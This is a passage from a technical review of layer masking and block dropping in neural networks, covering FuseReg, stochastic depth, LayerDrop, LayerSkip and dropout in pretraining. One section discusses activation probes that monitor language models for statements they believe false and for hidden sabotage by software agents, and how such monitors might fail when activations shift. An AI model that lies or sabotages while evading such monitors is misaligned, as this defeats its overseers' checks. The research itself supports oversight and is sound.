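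The UDify ablation shows that the layers are not interchangeable. It compares ways of mixing layers, not training with and without masking, so it does not show whether masking helped. Averaged over 89 collections of annotated sentences, UDify gave the right dictionary form for 90.4% of words when each task had its own layer weights, 89.0% when all tasks shared one set, and 88.7% with a simple sum of the layers. For grammatical relations, the figures were 80.4%, 79.5% and 79.3%. A regulariser strong enough to make all the weights equal would therefore probably lower scores on these tasks by one or two percentage points.

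Masking at a rate of 0.1 left the mix of layers far from even. After training, the weights for all four tasks were highest on the last three layers and low on the middle layers. The classifiers for dictionary forms and grammatical features also drew on the first three layers, probably because both tasks depend heavily on spelling. An uneven mix is to be expected from the earlier analysis of renormalised softmax weights, since masking adds no penalty where the remaining layers carry the same signal. Penalising the squares of the scores would push more directly towards an even mix, because scores of zero give every layer the same weight.

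Unlike most reading modules, UDify also trains BERT's weights, after a first pass with BERT frozen. BERT could therefore learn to encode the same information at several layers, which a frozen network can't do. Kondratyuk and Straka used many other regularisers, including hiding 20% of the words and raising BERT's ordinary dropout, so UDify's good results are not evidence for layer masking in particular.

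### Two information sources in a translation model

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating BERT into Neural Machine Translation*, randomly removed whole information sources instead of layers. They gave every layer of a translation model access to BERT's final output. Each encoder layer computes one attention result, $A$, from the model's own representation and another, $B$, from BERT's, and normally averages the two. With their drop-net trick, a layer uses only $A$ with probability $p/2$, only $B$ with probability $p/2$, and the average otherwise.

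The expected value is $(A+B)/2$ for every rate $p$, and the model uses this average after training. When one source is missing, the value differs from the average by $(A-B)/2$. For a linear reader with squared error, the method therefore adds a penalty of $p/4$ times the squared response to $A - B$. The penalty is largest at $p = 1$, when no layer receives both sources in the same step.

Zhu and colleagues tested rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 on English-to-German translation, with 160,000 training sentence pairs. Higher rates increased the training loss but reduced the loss on held-out sentences, as a useful regulariser should. They also improved BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, but the paper doesn't give a score for each rate, so the size of the gain is unclear. At a rate of 1, the full model scored 30.45, compared with 28.57 for a standard translation model, but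 that difference includes the benefit of adding BERT.

The experiment provides little evidence about dependence on single layers, because BERT contributes only its last layer. The translation model also rarely trains without BERT entirely. The random choice is made separately for each layer, so even at a rate of 1, BERT is missing from all six encoder layers in only one of 64 steps.

### An image decoder trained on random subsets of layers

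Du and colleagues provide a much fuller test. They train a decoder to turn the activations of DINOv3-L, a frozen pretrained image model, back into pictures. They also train a generator to produce new activations from random noise, and the decoder turns these activations into new pictures. The shallow layers of DINOv3-L hold fine detail and the deep ones hold more of the meaning, so the decoder reads the average of 23 layers.

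In standard training, the decoder always receives this full average. FuseReg, the regulariser that Du and colleagues propose, uses partial averages. For each training image, it removes every layer independently with probability $p$ and requires at least one layer to remain. If $S$ is the set of remaining layers and $f_k$ the activations of layer $k$, the decoder receives

$$z_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k$$

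and has to reproduce the original picture. The loss combines the pixel error, a measure of visual similarity and the verdict of a second network that learns to tell decoded pictures from real ones. After training, the decoder receives the average of all 23 layers.

At the default rate of 0.95, an average of 1.7 layers remain. All the layers remain in about one in $6 \times 10^{29}$ draws, so the decoder is effectively never trained on the input it will receive in use. At a rate of 0.05, all the layers remain in 31% of draws.

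FuseReg differs from masking a crosscoder because its decoder receives one averaged vector and cannot weight each layer separately. The decoder depends heavily on one layer only if it responds strongly to the directions in which that layer differs from the others. Standard training does little to prevent this. Du and colleagues give a two-layer example in which the first layer contains only noise $g$ and the second contains the signal $y$ minus the same noise. The average is $y/2$, so a decoder that doubles it is always right. Without the second layer, the same decoder outputs $2g$, which is unrelated to $y$.

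### The theorem behind FuseReg

Du and colleagues derive how the partial averages $z_S$ vary around the full average $\bar z$. If $r$ of the $K$ layers remain, each layer is equally likely to be among them, with probability $r/K$, so the expected value of $z_S$ is $\bar z$. This is true for every $r$, so it is also true overall.

To find the scatter, write $e_k = f_k - \bar z$ for the amount by which layer $k$ differs from the average. These differences sum to zero. Two given layers both remain with probability $r(r-1)/(K(K-1))$, and adding up the products of all pairs gives

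$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_S - \bar z)(z_S - \bar z)^\top\big] = c\,V, \qquad V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k e_k^\top.$$

The factor $c$ comes from the earlier formula for averaging over the kept layers. If exactly one layer is always kept, $c$ is 1 and the scatter equals the full disagreement between layers. If all layers are kept, $c$ is 0.

For a linear decoder $D$ with squared error and target $y$, the expected training loss is then

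$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D z_S - y\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|D\bar z - y\|^2 + c\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,\|D(f_k - \bar z)\|^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because the deviations average to zero. The second term penalises the decoder for responding to whatever distinguishes one layer from the rest. Suppose that, in some direction, the full average has variance $\lambda$ and the layers vary around it with variance $\gamma$. If neither variation is correlated with variation in other directions, the best linear decoder multiplies its usual response in that direction by $\lambda/(\lambda + c\gamma)$. When the two variances are equal, the response falls by 0.25% at a rate of 0.05 and by 42% at a rate of 0.95.

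The decoder in the experiments is a transformer, so the penalty describes it only roughly.

Another result is that the loss on any particular set of layers is at most the average training loss divided by the probability of drawing that set. At a rate of 0.95, this guarantees only that the loss on a given single layer is at most 43 times the average. The bound is useless for the full set, so the decoder's performance with all layers has to be measured.

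### Reconstruction at different drop rates

Du and colleagues trained a decoder at each of eight rates and tested each decoder on 50,000 images with three inputs: all 23 layers, seven layers from the deeper half, and layer 11 alone. They measured reconstruction quality with rFID and with peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is given in decibels (dB) and is higher for better reconstructions. rFID uses the features of an image classifier to compare the statistics of all the reconstructions with those of real pictures, and is lower when they are more alike. The table also lists the theoretical penalty strength $c$ for each rate.

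| Drop rate | Penalty strength $c$ | All 23 layers: PSNR | All 23 layers: rFID | Seven layers: PSNR | Layer 11 alone: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 0 | 27.10 | 0.189 | 12.54 | 15.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 28.59 | 0.273 | 19.78 | 20.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.0053 | 28.58 | 0.285 | 20.52 | 21.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.021 | 28.48 | 0.294 | 22.05 | 22.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 28.43 | 0.294 | 22.93 | 23.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 28.20 | 0.322 | 23.47 | 24.58 |
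| 0.9 | 0.51 | 27.60 | 0.415 | 23.62 | 24.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 27.52 | 0.421 | 23.77 | 25.13 |

With reduced inputs, quality improves with every increase in the drop rate. Between the lowest and highest rates, the PSNR from layer 11 alone rises by 9.3 dB, which means the squared pixel error falls to roughly one ninth. More than half of this gain appears at a rate of 0.05, although $c$ is still tiny there. Even rare exposure to missing layers during training seems to make the decoder much better at handling them.

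With all 23 layers, PSNR also rises at first, from 27.10 to 28.59 dB, although in the linear model masking can only reduce accuracy when no layer is missing. A likely reason is that the standard decoder in the first row was trained with Gaussian noise added to its input, while the FuseReg decoders were not. Removing the noise could by itself make clean reconstructions sharper. Among the seven decoders trained without noise, PSNR falls steadily as the masking rate rises, as the linear model predicts. A decoder trained with neither noise nor masking would show how much of the initial gain comes from masking.

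The worsening rFID reflects a loss of realism that PSNR does not measure. At a rate of 0.95, the reconstructions are closer to the originals pixel by pixel than those of the standard decoder, but as a set they look less like real pictures. Slight blurring could explain this, because when a partial input leaves some detail uncertain, a smooth compromise keeps the pixel error low but looks less natural.

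A FuseReg decoder can also replace a specialised one. On the seven-layer input, it reached a PSNR of 23.77 dB, compared with 22.58 dB for a decoder trained only on those seven layers. The specialised decoder had the better rFID, 0.30 against 0.60. It too was trained with noise, so part of the PSNR difference may again come from the noise.

### Dependence on individual layers

Du and colleagues tested dependence on single layers by removing each layer in turn from the 23-layer input. Removing one shallow layer reduced the standard decoder's PSNR by as much as 3 dB, which doubles the mean squared pixel error. The FuseReg decoder always lost less than 0.5 dB, which is at most about 12% more error. Each layer makes up only 1/23 of the average, so a 3 dB loss suggests that the standard decoder greatly amplifies the small amount of shallow detail in its input.

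FuseReg reduced this fragility without making the layers contribute equally. The Shapley values kept broadly the same order, with the five shallowest layers still at the top. The decoder trained with masking therefore still relied on the layers with the most useful detail, but it also learned to recover much of that detail from other layers when one was missing. For a user worried about losing a layer, this is better than equal weights.

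The FuseReg decoder also reconstructed pictures better from each of the 23 layers alone. When layers were added in random order, its reconstruction quality started higher and levelled off sooner. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in plain squared error, so PSNR's logarithmic scale does not fully explain it.

Some of this advantage may come from training with missing layers, as with masked crosscoders. A small leave-one-out loss therefore does not show that the decoder has changed which layers it uses when all are present.

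### Controls with noise and ordinary dropout

Any damage to the input might make a decoder more robust, so Du and colleagues compared FuseReg with three other kinds: adding independent Gaussian noise, dropping whole image patches (tokens), and dropping individual entries of the activation vectors (channels). They adjusted all three so that the expected squared change to the input matched that of FuseReg at a rate of 0.95. These decoders trained for 5 passes through the data instead of 16, so the FuseReg figures are lower than before.

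| Damage during training | All 23 layers: PSNR | Seven layers: PSNR | Layer 11 alone: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24.12 | 13.18 | 18.24 |
| Token dropout | 16.79 | 13.02 | 15.54 |
| Channel dropout | 14.02 | 13.78 | 14.15 |
| FuseReg | 26.12 | 23.14 | 24.13 |

This is the best available evidence that removing whole layers has an effect that ordinary noise does not. On seven layers, the FuseReg decoder leads by more than 9 dB. The two dropout decoders are weak baselines because they reconstruct even undamaged input poorly, so the comparison with Gaussian noise is more informative.

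FuseReg and Gaussian noise do the same amount of damage, but they distribute it very differently. Since the layers' deviations sum to zero, they span at most 22 directions for each image patch, out of 1,024. All of FuseReg's damage falls in those directions, compared with only about 2% of the damage from Gaussian noise. Another control could confine Gaussian noise to the same directions. If it worked as well as FuseReg, the benefit would come from covering the right directions, and real combinations of layers would not be necessary.

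### Generated images

Du and colleagues also tested whether a more tolerant decoder improves pictures from a generator, whose activations always contain some error. They changed only the decoder, keeping the generator and its 50,000 sampled activations fixed. They measured the results with gFID, which works like rFID but compares generated pictures with real ones, so lower is better. They ran the generator with and without guidance, a technique that steers each step of generation towards better samples. Their version moves the generator's final prediction further away from a rougher one taken from its middle layers.

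| Drop rate | Without guidance | With guidance | Seven-layer samples, without guidance | Seven-layer samples, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 3.01 | 1.25 | 27.73 | 16.35 |
| 0.05 | 3.15 | 1.48 | 6.24 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 1.49 | 4.30 | 3.15 |
| 0.3 | 2.92 | 1.41 | 2.68 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.82 | 1.44 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| 0.7 | 2.68 | 1.43 | 2.42 | 1.86 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 | 1.27 | 1.96 | 1.46 |
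| 0.95 | 2.21 | 1.25 | 1.92 | 1.42 |

In the last two columns, decoders built for 23 layers receive averages of seven layers from a different generator. The standard decoder fails on this input, while the best FuseReg decoder comes within 0.35 of a decoder built for seven layers. This confirms that FuseReg achieves its training goal of making a decoder tolerant of changes in the mix of layers.

In the first two columns, the generator and decoder both use all 23 layers, which is a more ordinary setup. Without guidance, FuseReg at a rate of 0.95 lowers gFID from 3.01 to 2.21. With guidance, both decoders score 1.25. Low rates give worse scores than the standard decoder with and without guidance, so the small amount of masking that gave the best clean reconstructions is a poor choice for generation.

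Du and colleagues also measured the average distance between generated and real pictures across the features of six image models. By this measure, FuseReg did slightly worse than the standard decoder without guidance (6.23 against 6.01) and worse with it (3.49 against 3.06). The improvement in gFID without guidance may therefore reflect qualities to which the single image classifier used to compute gFID is especially sensitive.

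### Why the gain vanishes under guidance

Du and colleagues attribute the result to the directions of the generator's errors. Without guidance, the errors are large and move the activations far from those of real images, partly along the directions in which layers disagree. FuseReg makes the decoder tolerant of errors in those directions. With guidance, the activations probably stay closer to real ones, where the standard decoder already works well, and most of the remaining error lies outside the 22 directions that FuseReg covers.

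The scores during training fit this account. With guidance, FuseReg's advantage in gFID shrank from 0.23 after 20 passes through the data to 0.06 after 40, 0.01 after 60 and zero after 80. Without guidance, it grew from 0.30 to 0.80. But Du and colleagues infer the direction of the errors from such scores rather than measuring it, and they describe the explanation only as likely.

With a smaller generator, FuseReg improved gFID from 13.83 to 11.75 without guidance but worsened it from 4.66 to 5.96 with guidance. The explanation does not account for the worse result. A smaller generator should make larger errors, so FuseReg should help it more. If the remaining errors simply lay outside the directions that FuseReg covers, FuseReg should have had no effect.

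The difference in noise training could account for this. Gaussian noise makes the standard decoder somewhat tolerant of errors in all 1,024 directions. The FuseReg decoders trained without it, so they would do better on errors along the disagreement directions and worse on others. The results at low masking rates are consistent with this, because a decoder trained at 0.05 gains little from masking to offset the lack of noise. Among the decoders trained without noise, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.95 improves gFID from 1.48 to 1.25 even with guidance. Masking may therefore still help under guidance, but only enough to make up for the missing noise. Training one decoder with both and another with neither would test this.

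### Masking the generator's input

Du and colleagues also applied layer masking to the generator. They trained it to predict the clean average of all layers from a noisy average of only some of them, much as a masked crosscoder is trained to restore what is missing. They tested a small generator on three image models, DINOv3-L, SigLIP2-L and EUPE-B, and a large one on DINOv3-L only. All scores are gFID after 40 passes through the data.

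| Generator | No masking | Masking for decoder only | Masking for generator only | Masking for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, DINOv3-L | 13.96 | 12.96 | 12.09 | 9.93 |
| Small, SigLIP2-L | 13.77 | 9.73 | 11.26 | 8.26 |
| Small, EUPE-B | 12.17 | 8.52 | 11.10 | 8.00 |
| Large, without guidance | 2.91 | 2.38 | 2.96 | 2.42 |
| Large, with guidance | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.67 | 1.58 |

For the small generator, masking both parts lowers gFID by 29% to 40% across all three image models. Du and colleagues also used gFID to choose the best masking rates from a grid, so the gains are probably slightly overstated. For the large generator, masking the input brings no benefit. A generator with more capacity may already learn how the layers relate, in which case masking only makes its task harder. Results from small reading modules may therefore not apply to large ones.

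### Probes that monitor language models

Probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's activations, are a natural use for layer masking because developers may keep using them while the underlying model changes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a language model believes to be false. They trained the probes on 163,016 conversations and records of models using software tools. The probes read six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

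Hollinsworth and colleagues compare several ways of combining layers, which differ in how much they depend on any single layer. The simplest trains a separate probe on each layer and takes an equally weighted average of the scores from all probes that reach an adequate training loss. If all six qualify, a complete failure at one layer can change the final score by at most a sixth of its range. Averaging provides this protection without masking, but a separate probe cannot detect a pattern that appears only when two layers are read together.

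Their more flexible designs can detect such patterns. One joins the activations of all six layers and compresses them before classifying. The other, the axial probe, is a small transformer that attends first across tokens and then across layers. Either probe could still rely almost entirely on one layer, so layer masking could be useful in both.

On one benchmark for detecting hidden sabotage by models working as software agents, the strongest probes ranked a harmful step above a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. These results are for a fixed model, so they don't show how well the probes would work if further training shifted some of its activations. To test this, researchers could train the axial probe with and without layer masking, train the language model further, and then compare both versions of the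 probe with the average of separate probes.

The six layers are 12% of the model's depth apart, or about seven layers in a 60-layer model, so they should be less similar than the neighbouring layers in most crosscoder experiments. A probe would have fewer near-copies to use when masking removes a layer, so masking would probably reduce its performance more. But widely spaced layers may also be less likely to shift together when the model changes, in which case spreading a probe's evidence across them would offer more protection.

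## Training experiments in which blocks of the network itself are dropped

Unlike layer masking, block dropping can change how the network computes and stores information. In experiments published between 2016 and 2019, block dropping made classifiers and translation models more accurate, especially when training data were scarce. This gain mostly disappears with abundant data. Block dropping also produced networks that still worked after losing half their layers. The main studies did not test networks on data unlike their training data, so neither result implies better performance on such data. They also did not measure where in the network features lie.

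### Why a network still works when a block is skipped

Block dropping usually relies on residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. When a block is skipped, the next one receives a vector that lacks only the skipped block's update. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, so skipping a layer would give the next one a representation it had not been trained to process.

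In a residual network with three linear blocks, the output is $(1+f_3)(1+f_2)(1+f_1)h_0$, which expands into eight terms, one for each path through or around the blocks. Skipping one block removes the four terms that include it and leaves the other four. In 2016, Veit, Wilber and Belongie argued that residual networks therefore behave like ensembles of many shallower networks.

*FractalNet* (Larsson, Maire and Shakhnarovich, 2016) suggests instead that each block may change its input only slightly, so that removing one affects the rest of the network like a small amount of noise. An ensemble tolerates a missing block because other paths carry similar information. A network that refines its input gradually may tolerate the loss without holding redundant copies of features, because no single block matters much.

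### Stochastic depth

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, introduced block dropping for residual image classifiers. For each small batch of training images, block $\ell$ stays in the network with survival probability $s_\ell$. If $b_\ell$ is 1 for a block that stays and 0 for one that training skips, the update is

$$h_\ell = \text{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell\, f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

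Early blocks extract simple features that later ones need, so Huang and colleagues let the survival probability fall with depth:

$$s_\ell = 1 - \frac{\ell}{L}(1 - s_L).$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of blocks in a training step:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} s_\ell = L - \frac{(1-s_L)(L+1)}{2}.$$

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* trains a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The probability that a block is kept in a training step falls linearly with depth, reaching $s_L = 0.5$ at the last block. A step therefore uses 40.25 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. All 54 are kept in only about one step in 22 million, and training takes roughly 176,000 steps, so the full network used after training has almost certainly never been trained as a whole.

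After training, the network keeps every block but multiplies the output of block $\ell$ by $s_\ell$, the fraction of the time it was present during training. For linear blocks, this gives exactly the average output of all the shortened networks. Suppose two blocks each triple their input by adding twice its value to it, and each survives half the time. The four possible networks multiply the input by 1, 3, 3 and 9, an average of 4. After rescaling, each block doubles its input, so together they multiply it by 4. In a real network the match is only approximate because the blocks are not linear.

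The table gives the error rates that Huang and colleagues report. Augmentation means showing the network shifted and mirrored copies of the training images.

| Data and network | Error with all blocks (%) | Error with stochastic depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 6.41 | 5.25 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers, no augmentation | 13.63 | 11.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,202 layers | 6.67 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 110 layers | 27.76 | 24.98 |
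| CIFAR-100, 110 layers, no augmentation | 44.74 | 37.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 152 layers | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| ImageNet, 152 layers | 21.78 | 21.98 |

The paper's text gives the baseline error for CIFAR-100 with augmentation as 27.22%, not 27.76%, which would reduce the gain from 2.8 points to 2.2. Training time on CIFAR-10 fell by about a quarter, from 20 hours 42 minutes to 15 hours 7 minutes.

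The benefit of stochastic depth depends on the amount of data. Huang and colleagues trained on 45,000 images for CIFAR-10, about 600,000 for SVHN and 1.2 million for ImageNet, where stochastic depth did not help. They point out that 120 passes through ImageNet with stochastic depth take about as long as 90 without it, and give an error of 21.98% rather than 23.06%. But the last 30 passes used a lower learning rate, and the baseline's error fell to 21.78% when it also ran for 120 passes. A baseline whose learning rate was lowered earlier might have matched stochastic depth in the same training time.

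Easier optimisation could explain much of the improvement on the smaller datasets. In very deep networks, the gradients that reach the first layers can become too small to train them well. Skipping blocks shortens the gradients' path, and Huang and colleagues found larger gradients at the first convolutional layer throughout training. The 1,202-layer result fits this explanation, because without stochastic depth that network did worse than the 110-layer one. Huang and colleagues also suggest that training averages over many networks of different depths, but neither this nor easier optimisation requires features to spread across layers.

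### Schedules that favour early layers

Survival probabilities that fall with depth favour larger contributions from early layers over an even spread. If each layer in the linear model has its own drop rate $p_\ell$, expected error is lowest when $p_\ell a_\ell$ is the same for every layer, so the best contribution $a_\ell$ is inversely proportional to the drop rate. Training drops the first of the 54 blocks 0.9% of the time and the last 50% of the time, so if both could supply the same signal, the first should contribute 54 times as much. A real first block cannot compute everything the last one can, but the schedule still favours computing features early where possible.

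Huang and colleagues found that this schedule did better than a uniform survival probability at every value of $s_L$ they tried. They did not test a survival probability that rises with depth. The falling schedule also drops fewer blocks than the uniform one, which could explain part of its advantage. At $s_L = 0.5$, it removes 13.75 blocks on average, while the uniform schedule removes 27.

### Drop-path in FractalNet

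FractalNet has no residual connections. It builds each section of the network from parallel columns with different numbers of layers, joined at regular intervals by averaging. The construction rule is

$$F_{C+1}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F_C(F_C(z)) + \text{conv}(z)\big],$$

where $F_1$ is a single convolutional layer and adjacent joins merge into one average. Each new column is therefore twice as deep as the previous one.

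Larsson and colleagues train FractalNet with drop-path, which removes inputs to the joins. In half of the training steps, drop-path removes each input with probability 0.15 but leaves every join at least one. In the other half, it keeps only one column active throughout the network. The joins average the remaining inputs, so the scale stays constant. Drop-path discourages one column from merely correcting another, just as masking in the linear model heavily penalises contributions that cancel.

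With drop-path, the error of a 20-layer FractalNet trained without augmentation fell from 35.34% to 28.20% on CIFAR-100 and from 10.18% to 7.33% on CIFAR-10. With standard augmentation, it fell from 5.22% to 4.60% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 23.30% to 23.73% on CIFAR-100. Larsson and colleagues credit drop-path with the improvements, but the regularised networks also used ordinary dropout at rates of up to 40%, so the separate effect of drop-path is unknown.

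Drop-path also makes single columns usable on their own. On CIFAR-100 without augmentation, the deepest column alone had an error of 29.05%, less than one point above the full network. Larsson and colleagues take such results as evidence against the ensemble account, because combining paths adds little. But in their experiment with a narrower 40-layer network, combining the columns lowered the error from 31.31% for the best single column to 27.40%.

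That experiment also shows how much training difficulty can affect the results. Ordinary training failed on a plain 40-layer network, which had an error of 38.84%. The same layers had an error of 31.75% when trained as a column of FractalNet and then extracted. For columns of 5, 10 and 20 layers, training inside FractalNet made almost no difference.

### LayerDrop: transformers of adjustable depth

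Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) applied block dropping to transformers in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*. Their method, LayerDrop, skips each layer with the same probability, usually 0.2. They wanted to train one network from which users could extract shallower ones. The full-size results below include perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word (lower is better), and MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

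| Task | Standard training | LayerDrop, same depth | LayerDrop, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.7 (16 layers) | 18.3 | 17.7 (40 layers) |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 29.3 (6 encoder layers) | 29.6 | 30.2 (12 encoder layers) |
| RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia, MNLI accuracy (%) | 89.0 (24 layers) | 89.2 | – |
| RoBERTa on more data, MNLI accuracy (%) | 90.2 (24 layers) | 90.1 | 90.4 (48 layers) |

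At equal depth, LayerDrop's gains are small, and on MNLI they disappear when RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, trains on more data. The larger improvements come from networks that LayerDrop made it possible to train, which is a benefit to optimisation, as with stochastic depth. The translation model with 12 encoder layers failed to train without LayerDrop, although Fan and colleagues note that better initialisation might also have solved the problem.

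To shorten a network, Fan and colleagues remove every other layer. A 16-layer language model trained with LayerDrop and cut to eight layers had a validation perplexity of 20.78, and further training improved it only to 20.56. At a drop rate of 0.2, training removes eight or more of the 16 layers in just 0.7% of steps, so the network tolerates losing far more layers than it usually lost during training. A network trained without LayerDrop performed poorly when cut the same way.

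Shortened networks can also beat small ones trained from scratch. A 12-layer RoBERTa cut to six layers and then fine-tuned reached 82.9% on MNLI, compared with 82.3% for a RoBERTa trained with six layers and 81.6% for DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT. Cut to three layers, it reached 78.6%, half a point above a RoBERTa trained with three, but it scored lower than that model on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases (75.1 against 79.4).

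In networks trained with LayerDrop, removing consecutive layers did much more harm than removing alternate ones, and the first and last layers remained the most important. Apparently, only neighbouring layers can substitute for each other. This suggests that LayerDrop protects a network against losing one layer without making that layer's information available at every depth.

### LayerSkip: stopping early

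Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, brought block dropping to larger language models that generate text. They wanted the models to finish easy predictions in their early layers and so save computation. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, they increase the drop rate with depth:

$$p_\ell = p_{\max}\big(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\big).$$

In the experiments with Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, $p_{\max}$ is 0.1. The last layer is therefore dropped a tenth of the time, and on average only 1.4 layers are dropped at once. In the experiments that train a model from scratch, the drop rates also rise during training.

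LayerSkip also uses an early-exit loss. Training passes the vectors from intermediate layers through the model's normal output step and penalises wrong next-token predictions, with more weight on later layers. Computing this loss for every layer at every step would slow training and make the last layer less accurate, so training for Llama 2 7B uses every eighth layer at each step, rotating the selection between steps.

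Elhoushi and colleagues continued training Llama 2 7B on 52 billion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 419 billion. They compared the resulting models with the originals, running each with all its layers or only the first half. All scores below except perplexity are percentages.

| Model and test | All layers, original | All layers, LayerSkip | First half, original | First half, LayerSkip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
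| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| Llama 2 7B, HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 57.0 | 56.6 | 31.5 | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU (exam questions) | 46.0 | 43.1 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA (open questions) | 58.5 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 66.5 | 60.5 | 27.6 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 65.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 14.8 |

The half-depth models improve greatly in perplexity but still answer few open questions correctly. At full depth, accuracy falls, most of all for Llama 3 on MMLU. LayerSkip may not be the only cause of this drop, because the original models did not receive the extra training. Continuing to train the original models on the same tokens without LayerSkip would show how much of the drop the new data caused.

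Fine-tuning on a narrow task gave better results. A 24-layer model learned to turn spoken-style requests into structured commands, with only exact matches counted as correct. The standard version scored 85.9% with all layers and 0% when it stopped early. The LayerSkip version scored 82.9% with all layers, 79.4% with 12 and 62.9% with six. The early layers can also draft several tokens for the later layers to check together, which made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times faster across the models and tasks in the study.

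The early-exit loss probably accounts for most of this tolerance. In 1.5-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, the perplexity of the middle layer rose sharply as training data grew, unless training included the early-exit loss. Block dropping alone only reduced the rise. The early-exit loss trains middle layers to produce a usable prediction, whereas block dropping only makes later layers unreliable. LayerSkip shifts computation towards the start of the network, which is a different aim from spreading each feature over many layers.

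### Perturbing blocks without removing them

Some methods change a block's output instead of removing it. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) describes Shake-Shake and ShakeDrop as methods that randomly scale the outputs of residual branches. Shake-Shake gives each block two parallel branches, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and adds $\alpha B_1 + (1-\alpha)B_2$ to the stream, with a new $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 at each training step. After training, both branches get a weight of one half. ShakeDrop uses a single branch and selects blocks at random, as stochastic depth does, but multiplies their output by a random number instead of zero.

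For a linear reader with squared error, the noise that Shake-Shake adds to the forward computation has the same effect as the drop-net trick of Zhu and colleagues at a rate of one third. Both add a penalty equal to one twelfth of the squared response to the difference between the two sources, which discourages later layers from relying on that difference. But the two branches are at the same depth, so the penalty does not encourage the network to spread a feature across layers.

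### Where developers use dropping now

Dropping parts of the network has become less common as language-model developers have moved to training in a single pass over very large collections of text, which gives the network little opportunity to memorise any one example. BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.1. Elhoushi and colleagues note that the papers on GPT-3 and Llama do not mention dropout, and that Google's PaLM used none in pretraining but a rate of 0.1 for fine-tuning on small datasets. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already proposed a dropout rate of zero in the first pass through the data and higher rates in later passes.

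Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) ran the most direct recent test in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters with rates including 0 and 0.3. Models without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage, even though fine-tuning for that task used dropout in every case. The advantage on MNLI was marginal. On the larger Pythia model, a rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3, averaged over three runs.

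Liu and colleagues also tried dropout during only the first 35% of training, because earlier work on other networks had found that this could reduce underfitting. It still gave worse results than no dropout. The experiments support leading developers' practice of training without dropout, but the largest model tested is small by current standards, so they do not measure how much dropout would worsen results in models the size of those developers'.

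*No Train No Gain* (2023) found a similar result for block dropping in language models. Dropping layers did not improve BERT pretraining under a fixed computing budget, but it did prevent overfitting when the model went through the same data many times. The original study of that method had trained for 186 passes, compared with 40 for BERT. If developers run short of new text and repeat their data more often, block dropping could become useful again.

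Vision models more often train for many passes over a fixed set of images, which suits block dropping better. Elhoushi and colleagues list the drop rates for ConvNeXt, a family of image classifiers from 2022. The rates rise from 0.1 for the smallest model to 0.5 for the largest on ImageNet, but only from 0 to 0.2 on the much larger ImageNet-22K. In speech recognition, Pham and colleagues used stochastic depth in 2019 to train very deep transformers, and Fan and colleagues cite that work as evidence that the method regularises. In these examples, dropping is most useful when a network is large relative to its data.

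### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Huang et al. and Larsson et al. tested their classifiers on held-out images from the same collections as the training images. Their results therefore do not show whether dropping blocks helps under distribution shift, where test data differ systematically from training data, for example when a model trained on photographs is tested on drawings.

There is better evidence for very heavy ordinary dropout during fine-tuning. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) had already reported that dropout at this stage reduced one pretrained network's errors from about 118 to 92, but on test data from the same distribution as the training data. In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout* (2024), Zhang and Bottou raised the rate to about 90% for the vector that feeds the final classifier, and tested the networks under distribution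 shift. They found that this gave higher accuracy than ensembles or averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks. Training from scratch is nearly impossible at such rates, but a pretrained network already has useful features.

A classifier that identifies cows mainly by the grass around them will do well on ordinary photographs but fail on a cow at the beach. If training repeatedly hides most of the features, the classifier also has to use the animal's shape, which it would otherwise ignore. Relying on several features helps only if they do not all fail on the same images.

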